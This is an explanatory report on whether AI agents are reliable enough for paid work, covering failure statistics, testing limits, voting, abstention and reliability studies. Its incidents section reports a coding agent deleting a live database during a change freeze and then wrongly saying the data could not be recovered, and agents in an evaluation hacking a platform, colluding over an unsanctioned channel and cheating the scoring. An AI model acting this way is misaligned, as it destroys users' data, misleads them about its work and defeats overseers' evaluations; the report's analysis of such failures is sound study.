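Recent evidence on how fast algorithms improve is mixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that on four of six tasks, the accuracy attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute stayed fairly stable over time. But Mertens and colleagues found that newer models beat older ones of similar size on both short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones of the same age mainly on short tasks.

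Making the curve steeper would reduce the data needed far more than lowering it would. Raising the exponent α from 0.1 to 0.2 would mean that each tenfold cut in error took 100,000 times as much data, instead of ten billion times as much. Hestness and colleagues had found no method that made the curve steeper by 2017, as new network designs left the exponent almost unchanged.

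## How rare must the worst failures be, and can testing show it?

How reliable an agent must be for a job depends mostly on how bad its worst failures could be. A firm might tolerate an agent that misfiles one document in 100, but not one that deletes a customer database once in 1,000 tasks. A natural benchmark is how often people fail badly at the same work.

### How reliable people are

The United States has about one road death for every 100 million miles driven. Alyssavance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which gives one fatal error in ten billion decisions. The post gives this as a success rate of 99.999999999%, which has one nine too many, and its figures for pilots and soldiers have the same error. The table gives the corrected percentages.

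| Activity | Assumptions | One fatal error in | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | One death per 100 million miles, 100 decisions a mile | 10 billion | 99.99999999% |
| Flying an airliner | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights, 100 chances to crash per flight | 1 billion | 99.9999999% |
| Military shooting | Ten accidental deaths in 1 billion rounds | 100 million | 99.999999% |
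| Cosmetic surgery | One death in 300,000 operations, 200 chances to kill per operation | 60 million | 99.999998% |

The best AI result in the same post came from Redwood Research, a safety organisation whose text generators reached about 99.997% reliability, or one error in 33,000. By this count, drivers' fatal errors are about 300,000 times rarer.

Several readers thought the comparison unfair to machines. Few of the 100 decisions a driver makes each mile could kill someone, and a driver who drifts out of lane can usually steer back. If only one decision a mile could kill, the fatal error rate would be one in 100 million, which is two fewer nines of reliability for the same driving. Another reader recalled that pilots make a mistake about every six minutes but have time to notice and correct it.

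As with safer roads, some of this reliability comes from the conditions. One reader pointed out that surgery was much deadlier before better tools, procedures and training. People also tend not to create jobs they would be hopeless at, so a list of dangerous jobs that people do well is a biased sample.

One reader wanted to compare machines with a rested, attentive driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, notes that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing those crashes would raise the standard by only about a quarter of a nine. Another reader replied that machines should be compared with the drivers they replace. Robotaxis first replace taxi drivers, who are probably sober, but cheap rides might also replace some trips by drunk drivers.

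People are far less reliable at mental work where a mistake kills nobody. The human raters in Li and colleagues' test chose wrongly 4% or 10% of the time, depending on the version of the question. METR, drawing on research into human slips, tried a reliability ceiling of 99.5% even for trivial tasks. Offices can run on one or two nines of reliability because, as one of alyssavance's readers observed, institutions stop most individual mistakes from becoming catastrophes. A machine that replaces a clerk therefore doesn't need a driver's ten nines, unless it can do damage that the clerk couldn't. For example, a clerk who mistakenly started refunding a long list of customers would take hours, and someone would probably notice.

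### What safety engineers require

Engineers set stricter limits on failures with worse consequences. A *safety integrity level* is a grade that specifies roughly how rarely a safety function may fail. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the levels used in several industries. The top level of IEC 61508, a standard that applies across industries, allows about one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of continuous operation. For equipment that operates only occasionally, the same level covers a range from one failure in 10,000 uses, the limit Lohn gives, to one in 100,000, the limit Rabanser and colleagues give. Aviation's strictest target, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, is ten times as demanding as the limit for continuous operation.

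Carmakers choose a level based on how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could stay in control. An airbag that inflates for no reason falls under the strictest level, and the loss of both rear lights falls under the mildest. Lohn points out that as cars become more automated, drivers are less available to take control, so some parts will need a stricter level than they have now.

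These targets can be stricter than what people achieve. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, the American death rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, or 27 times the limit in the strictest automotive level. The comparison is loose because that level applies to a single function of the car, not to the driver.

Lohn applied the targets to the best image classifiers of 2020. Even with five guesses per picture, the classifiers failed more than once in 100 uses, which met only the lowest grade. A system that classified ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to meet even aviation's mildest target of one failure in 1,000 hours. It could make at most one mistake in 36 trillion images to meet the strictest. This calculation is too harsh because it treats every wrong label as a failure of the whole system. A car's camera records the same pedestrian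 many times a second, so one mislabeled frame may not matter. Lohn acknowledges that a system can be more reliable than its parts, and that these classifiers already outperformed people.

Some standards avoid using failure rates for software. An American military standard that Lohn quotes states that the chance of a software function failing "cannot be based on historical data". With ordinary software, reviewers can instead read the code and check each decision the designers made. Nobody wrote a learned model's decisions as code that reviewers could check this way, so its developers depend more on testing.

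### The rule of three

If a system fails each run independently with probability *p*, its chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with the steps of a long task. To find the failure rate that a clean record can rule out, set that chance to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, *n* runs would all succeed less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

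It takes 30,000 runs without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs. An agent that attempted each of METR's 228 tasks once and passed them all would have shown only that its failure rate on such tasks was below 1.3%. In the refund example, the retailer could dismiss the reviewer only if the $100,000 mistake happened less than once in 150,000 refunds. Showing that would take 450,000 refunds without that mistake, or about 15 months at 1,000 a day. The supplier might well replace the model in that time, and the retailer would then have to restart the test.

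If one run fails, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to support the same claim of one failure in 10,000. Even a system with a true failure rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them has shown a failure rate below about 0.57%. Kaur argues that such a result is useful evidence against common failures, since 299 refusals in a row rule out a failure rate of 1%. It is nearly worthless for rare failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests is 77% as likely to refuse all 520 as a model that fails half as often, so a clean result barely distinguishes them.

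Testers can learn more by searching for failures than by waiting for them. In Kaur's illustration, an attack method makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If a model withstands the attack once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test questions in the previous comparison. It is hard to find such a method and to know those two percentages, especially for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

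### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Kalra and Paddock used the exact version of the rule of three to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless cars had driven roughly 275 million miles by June 2026, ten years after the report.

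Safety is easiest to show when the cars have a perfect record. To show that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, testers must record enough deaths to compare the two death rates.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no worse than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
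| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that testers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a 5% reduction in the death rate would raise the distance to 215 billion miles. The standard set by human drivers has also risen, as their death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone, and recommended simulation, pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

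*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without that distribution. It also makes little difference to the 11 billion, because about 99 people would die over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to be fairly accurate. The objection does hold for large improvements. For cars 90% safer than people, the formula behind the 11 billion gives only about 70 million miles, although even a record with no deaths would need 275 million.

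According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), cars might reach human safety sooner if they went into use early, which could save more lives overall than waiting for proof. But a crash caused by an unready car could turn the public against the whole industry.

### Large losses and shared faults

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often failures happen, but not on how much they cost. Suppose an agent causes a $100 loss once in 100 tasks, a $1,000 loss once in 1,000, and so on up to a $1 million loss once in a million. Each of the five kinds of loss costs an average of $1 a task, or $5 in total. In 72% of trials of 3,000 tasks, none of the three largest losses would occur, and the firm would typically estimate the cost at about $2 a task. In most of the other trials, a single $10,000 loss would push the estimate above the true figure, while a rarer $100,000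 loss would add $33 a task. When losses are *heavy-tailed*, as these are, the average from a trial of ordinary length is a poor guide to the true cost, because most of the expected cost comes from events that the trial is unlikely to include.

The rule also assumes that runs are independent. Suppose a tester runs an agent 100 times in each of 300 situations, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails in a given situation. Then 30,000 clean runs amount to 300 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, not 0.01%. Real agents fall between this extreme and full independence. In METR's repeated attempts, GPT-5 either passed every time or failed every time on about two-thirds of the tasks.

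*Common-mode failure*, in which one fault makes many copies of a system fail together, also makes the worst case worse. If 1,000 shops each employ a clerk, a trick that fools one clerk will not fool all the others, but if the shops all use the same refund agent, the trick might work on every copy. Lohn makes this argument about human operators, whose differences give some protection against a fleet-wide failure. Those differences also make people harder to test, because nobody can examine every driver in depth, while engineers can learn about all the copies of a program by studying one.

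Separate safeguards can share faults too. Two checks that each miss one bad action in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but still one in 100 if they always miss the same actions. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore lets testers multiply failure rates only if they have evidence that the safeguards fail independently, such as different code, training data, suppliers and causes of failure.

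### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

A count of failures doesn't show how close a model came to failing on the other runs. A model may answer a question safely every time in a short test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these small probabilities to predict what would happen with many more questions.

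They measured the chance that each question in a test would produce the bad behaviour. A tester can estimate this by asking the question many times or, for one specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Let *Q*(*n*) be the chance of a bad answer to the worst of *n* questions. The researchers found that it roughly follows

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *Cn*^(−*c*),

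where *C* and *c* are constants that they fitted to the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The formula then predicts about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 questions and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

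Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computing power to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer. The test questions also came from the same source as the later ones, so the forecasts do not cover new kinds of users or attackers who adapt. From an estimate within a factor of ten, a developer can learn that a failure is likely to appear after release. But the estimate is too rough for the retailer to know whether a mistake will happen once in 150,000 refunds or once in 15,000.

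Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured small probabilities of harmful answers by altering a model's internal activity to make such answers more common, then correcting for the alteration. For example, if the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write those same answers, the original's rate is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. This technique, called *importance sampling*, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original model, all harmless, would only show that its rate was below 0.6%.

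Their experiments also show that testing each question only once can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers made each request once. When they made each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Harmless rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another. The method also requires access to the model's inner workings, which most firms that rent a model do not have.

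### Two serious incidents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent could still make them. It then wrongly told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data himself, but if he had believed the agent, the loss could have been permanent.

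Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was responding by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes reduce the damage a bad command can do, but they do not make the underlying model less likely to issue one.

In the second incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack later led to a lawsuit (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments had used an unsanctioned channel. They found a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours and then worked together for days to make the scoring system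 accept it.

One could count this as a single failure or as 1,200. The agents' separate environments were supposed to keep them from influencing each other, but what one agent discovered changed what the others did. A tester who treated the agents as independent would greatly overestimate how much they had learned about the failure rate from the runs.

### Why incident counts give no rate

Neither incident is evidence of how often agents fail. A coding agent that deleted a database once in 10,000 comparable sessions would have an alarming record, but one that did so once in 10 million might have a better record than a human programmer. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, records the deletion but not how often people had used the agent without losing data. Public lists also omit unreported incidents.

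A larger count from OpenAI has the same problem. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of one in 1,250 if there were 100,000 test runs, but one in 1.25 million if there were 100 million. Even if the number of runs were known, the rate would apply only to the tests, some of which may have been designed to provoke bad behaviour. The count can also rise while agents become more reliable. If incidents increase fivefold while use increases tenfold, the failure rate halves.

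Interpreting a reported failure rate of zero requires the same information. A developer who rounds to the nearest whole percent could report four failures in 1,000 runs as 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) also found that companies count attempts differently. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks on which a model had 30 attempts. Neither number can simply be used as *n* in the rule of three.

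Incidents are still good evidence of what can go wrong, because one reproducible failure proves that a model can fail that way, as Kaur notes. No number of clean runs can rule that failure out. To turn such failures into rates, *R-BED* calls for testers to count each serious kind of failure separately, such as irreversible actions without human approval, and to report an upper limit on how often it happens across a known number of scenarios.

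## Can a dependable service be built from a model that errs?

A firm whose model fails too often can work around the failures instead of waiting for a better model. Engineers have long built dependable machines from parts that fail, by duplicating the parts, checking their output and limiting the damage a failure can do. The same methods work on language models, but each depends on conditions that much paid work does not meet.

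### Voting and shared mistakes

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question and the firm takes the majority's answer. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If the models always err on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the firm has paid for three models to get the accuracy of one.

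Voting cannot remove errors that all the models share. Suppose three models fail on the same 5% of questions and their other errors are independent. The vote is then wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more models with the same weakness would not bring that below 5%.

Real models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

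Buying models from different suppliers helps less than one might hope. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models with 10% error rates, that would cut how often both err from 4.2% to 3.3%, still more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. In the paper's tests, where each model's verdict was read from its internal activity, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the verdicts, it rose slightly.

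Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

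A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. All 67 models it tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

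*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable. It argues that agreement between models can identify correct answers better than a trained checker, but its explanation also depends on the models making different mistakes.

Voting is more useful when a firm does not know which model is best. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write 48 versions of a missile-defence program and ran each on a million random inputs. The versions failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that voted failed 131 times. Excluding one bad program lowers the first average to 173, so voting helped mainly by outvoting that program. It helped less with mistakes that many programs shared, such as computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

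### Handing over the doubtful cases

A system can also answer only when it is confident and pass the other cases to a person. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the trade-off between *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong.

Take the retailer from the refund example, whose machine gets 50 of every 1,000 requests wrong. Suppose the machine decides the requests it is most confident about, and a clerk reviews its decisions on the others. With the same costs as before, and most of the errors among the low-confidence requests, the results might look like this:

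| Requests decided without review | Errors among them | Risk | Saving per request, over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | −$3.00 |
| 800 | 16 | 2% | $2.82 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% | $4.89 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.3% | $4.77 |
| 0 | 0 | – | $4.50 |

The retailer saves the most by letting the machine decide half the requests without review. But if the machine's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, 25 of those 500 decisions would be wrong, the saving would fall to 75 cents, and the retailer would do much better to review everything.

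Models differ widely in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models 524 questions, and whether they would keep each answer and bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of the questions overall and 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about, although the second figure rests on only about two errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence did not help identify its right answers. DeepSeek-R1's confidence was misleading, since the model was right on only 11.3% of the tenth of questions it was most confident about. It may have misinterpreted the request, but a firm that used its stated confidence to decide which answers to check would have reviewed the right ones and let the wrong ones through.

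A confidence threshold that works for one group of customers may fail for another. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports tests of the model GPT-6 Luna in many languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model's error rate on the half of the questions it was most confident about was 8% in English but 29% in Urdu. No threshold lowered the error rate to 5% in any language on that test.

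An agent's behaviour may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than its stated confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), agents answered financial questions from a folder full of irrelevant documents. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88% of the time when it ended its search on its own, but only 44% when it used up its search budget and had to answer. A firm could send the questions that exhausted the budget, a fifth of the total, to an analyst, but about one in eight of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

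Raising coverage can also mean missing the cases that matter most. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, researchers calculated what would happen if an AI system cleared low-risk mammograms and radiologists read only the others. One threshold would cut the radiologists' reading by 47%, but they would never see 7% of the scans with cancer. A more cautious threshold would lower that share to 1%, but would cut the reading by only 17%.

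### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that combines voting with very small steps. Meyerson and colleagues tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

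MAKER made a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each request contained the solution strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

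If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the right one gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

At an error rate of one in 1,000, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the system completes all the moves 99.9% of the time. Without voting, it would almost certainly fail. At an error rate of 1%, the system would succeed only 34% of the time with a lead of three, but 99% of the time with a lead of four. Requiring a slightly larger lead can therefore make up for a much higher error rate.

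MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. One move took 18 rounds of voting, a sign that the model was more likely to err on some steps than on others.

Most paid work lacks several features of this puzzle. The researchers gave the model the strategy, so it never had to decide what to do, and everything else it needed to know fit in a few lines. Each step had exactly one right answer, so a program could count votes by looking for identical text. Handling a customer complaint rarely divides into such steps, and two good replies will almost never be identical. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but they used it to test how reliably models follow instructions, which matters in other work too.

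Voting on each step also fails if the model is usually wrong on even one step. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time, and the first to lead by ten only 2% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. With step-by-step voting, OpenAI's o4-mini could not reliably solve versions longer than 143 moves, even though the prompt contained the strategy. Letting the model plan eight moves ahead when the votes disagreed extended this to 195 moves. So a job can be divided too finely as well as too coarsely, because a model sometimes needs to see where a step leads to get it right.

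### Exact checking

Voting is unnecessary when a program can check whether an answer is right. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof written as code only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If a model proves a theorem in only 1% of independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 459 attempts, and the checker rejects the failed ones. AI systems that still make mistakes produced dependable mathematics this way in 2026. Their errors used computing time but did not end up in the accepted proofs.

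Lean does not check whether the theorem, as written in code, means what the mathematician intended. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, but that is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

Software tests are weaker because they try only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 1% of attempts, and the tests wrongly accept one faulty program in 200. If the firm keeps generating programs until one passes, the program it accepts has a one-in-three chance of being faulty. A test suite good enough for a careful programmer may therefore be too weak for a model that makes hundreds of attempts.

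All 48 missile-defence programs had passed 200 tests, but 21 of them later failed on at least one of the million inputs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Extra tests are easy to run when another program can supply the right answers, as in this experiment. For most new software no such program exists, and people have to decide what the right answers are.

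### Limiting the damage

A firm can reduce the cost of errors instead of preventing them. In the refund example, one $100,000 mistake in every 10,000 tasks turned a saving of $6 a task into a loss of $4. If the payment system stopped the model after $1,000 of unusual refunds and waited for a clerk's approval, the same mistake would cost an average of 10 cents a task, and the saving would be $5.90. This wouldn't require a more reliable model, but some honest customers would have to wait for the clerk.

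The payment system has to enforce such a limit, because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt, as the Replit agent did. Strict limits also make an agent less useful. For example, read-only access to a database prevents an agent from deleting it, but also from correcting a customer's address.

Delays and backups make some actions reversible. If the retailer holds every refund for a day, a clerk can cancel the bad ones if someone notices them in time. But once an agent has disclosed confidential data to a stranger, the disclosure cannot be undone.

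Firms can also release a new model in stages, which software engineers call *canarying*. They send it a small share of the work, watch for problems and gradually increase the share. This protects against common faults but does little about rare ones. If the retailer gave a new model 1% of its 1,000 daily requests, a fault that affected one request in 20 would almost certainly appear within a week. But showing that the model makes a mistake less than once in 10,000 requests would require 30,000 requests handled without one, which would take 3,000 days.

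Murphy and Underwood argue that staged release is also harder with learned models than with ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends on what users ask, which changes over time, and models running at once can affect one another, so engineers may have no stable baseline for comparison. Undoing a bad release can be difficult too, because engineers may not know whether the fault comes from the model, its data or its instructions, and training a replacement can take months.

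### What human reviewers miss

The break-even calculations assumed that reviewers catch 90% of errors no matter how often errors occur. Real reviewers get tired, and they may trust a machine that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the clerk, who now sees errors less often, catches only half of them. The share of requests with an uncaught error only halves, from 0.5% to 0.25%, even though the machine makes a tenth as many errors. At $1.50 a review, the cost of catching each error rises from $33 to $600, three times what an ordinary uncaught error costs. The retailer should then stop reviewing every request, because the machine makes fewer errors and the clerk catches a smaller share of them.

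Breast screening shows that even specialists find rare cases hard to spot. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that in Norway, where two radiologists read each scan, 23% of the cancers that screening detected were flagged by only one of them. If the two were equally good and their misses were independent, each would catch about 87% of cancers, and both would miss fewer than 2%. But when researchers who knew the diagnosis reviewed earlier scans, they classed 20–30% of cancers as missed. Hindsight makes a tumour easier to see, but the gap is large enough to suggest that human readers share blind spots too.

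A person checking a model's work may still catch mistakes that a second model would also make. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

Plausible errors take longer to find. In Manrique and colleagues' tests, only about half of the legal rules that models cited in written answers were correct. The rest were the wrong rules or did not exist, so a lawyer would have to look up every citation. Sánchez proposes that agents attach a "receipt" to each claim, a link to the document that supports it. This would save reviewers some searching, but they would still have to judge whether the document supports the claim.

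Firms can measure how many errors their reviewers catch by planting known ones. Airport security systems do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary bags. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 83% and 94%, as long as the planted errors resemble the real ones.

### Where the cost goes

These methods come closest to removing the obstacle when a program can check the result exactly and a failed attempt does no harm. Mathematics with a proof checker meets both conditions, and so does some programming. Errors then add only to the cost of computing, which falls as models get cheaper.

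In most office work, safeguards add labour costs, because people have to write the tests, set the limits and handle the cases the machine passes on. Some of these costs are fixed, which favours large operations. In the refund example, letting the machine decide half the requests alone saved 39 cents more per request than reviewing everything. At 1,000 requests a day, that is about $142,000 a year, which might pay for an engineer to build and maintain the system. At 50 requests a day, it is about $7,000, and the shop would be better off having a clerk review every refund.

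## Are AI agents becoming more reliable as they become more capable?

A shop that cannot afford safeguards has to wait for agents that need fewer of them. Two research groups have measured progress towards such agents, and their results look very different. METR estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete, and has found rapid improvement. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University gave agents the same tasks repeatedly to see how consistently they perform, and found much slower improvement.

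### What the Princeton study measured

The Princeton researchers took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. *Robustness* is whether it copes with small changes in conditions. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail, and *safety* is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. They split these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). They chose the metrics before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

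The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents built on these models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers who want refunds, cancellations or booking changes.

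Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data and tools, and injected technical faults with a probability of 20%. Agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and another AI model judged whether they had broken any rules.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores for the 15 agents. The table shows the average scores of the five least accurate and the five most accurate.

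| Metric | What a high score means | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy* | *More tasks done correctly* | *33%* | *77%* |
| Consistency: outcome | Repeated runs end the same way | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Consistency: choice of actions | Runs use a similar mix of actions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Consistency: order of actions | Runs take actions in a similar order | 0.69 | 0.71 |
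| Consistency: resources | Runs take similar time and money | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Robustness: faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Robustness: environment | Accuracy holds up when formats change | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robustness: prompts | Accuracy holds up when requests are reworded | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Predictability: calibration | Confidence matches the success rate | 0.54 | 0.86 |
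| Predictability: discrimination | Confidence is higher for successes than failures | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Predictability: Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual outcome | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Safety: compliance | Fewer tasks involve a broken rule | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Safety: harm severity | Violations are milder | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Accuracy was more than twice as high in the second group, but the overall reliability score, which excludes safety, rose only from 0.73 to 0.85. Across the 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

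### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

To calculate outcome consistency, let *p* be the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. The score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent handles a refund correctly in all five runs, it scores 1. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Outcome consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails a task all five times also scores 1. The least accurate agent in the study completed only 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

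The first version of the study used a formula that scored a task zero whenever its runs disagreed, so four successes in five runs scored the same as two. Readers noticed the mistake and Princeton corrected it. Scores for the 14 models in the first version ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, while the corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. At 0.87, two runs of the same task have different outcomes about 8% of the time, compared with about 28% at 0.55.

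Some of this variation remains even when engineers turn off a model's deliberate randomness, as the researchers did wherever they could. The hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how busy the server is, which can change the output.

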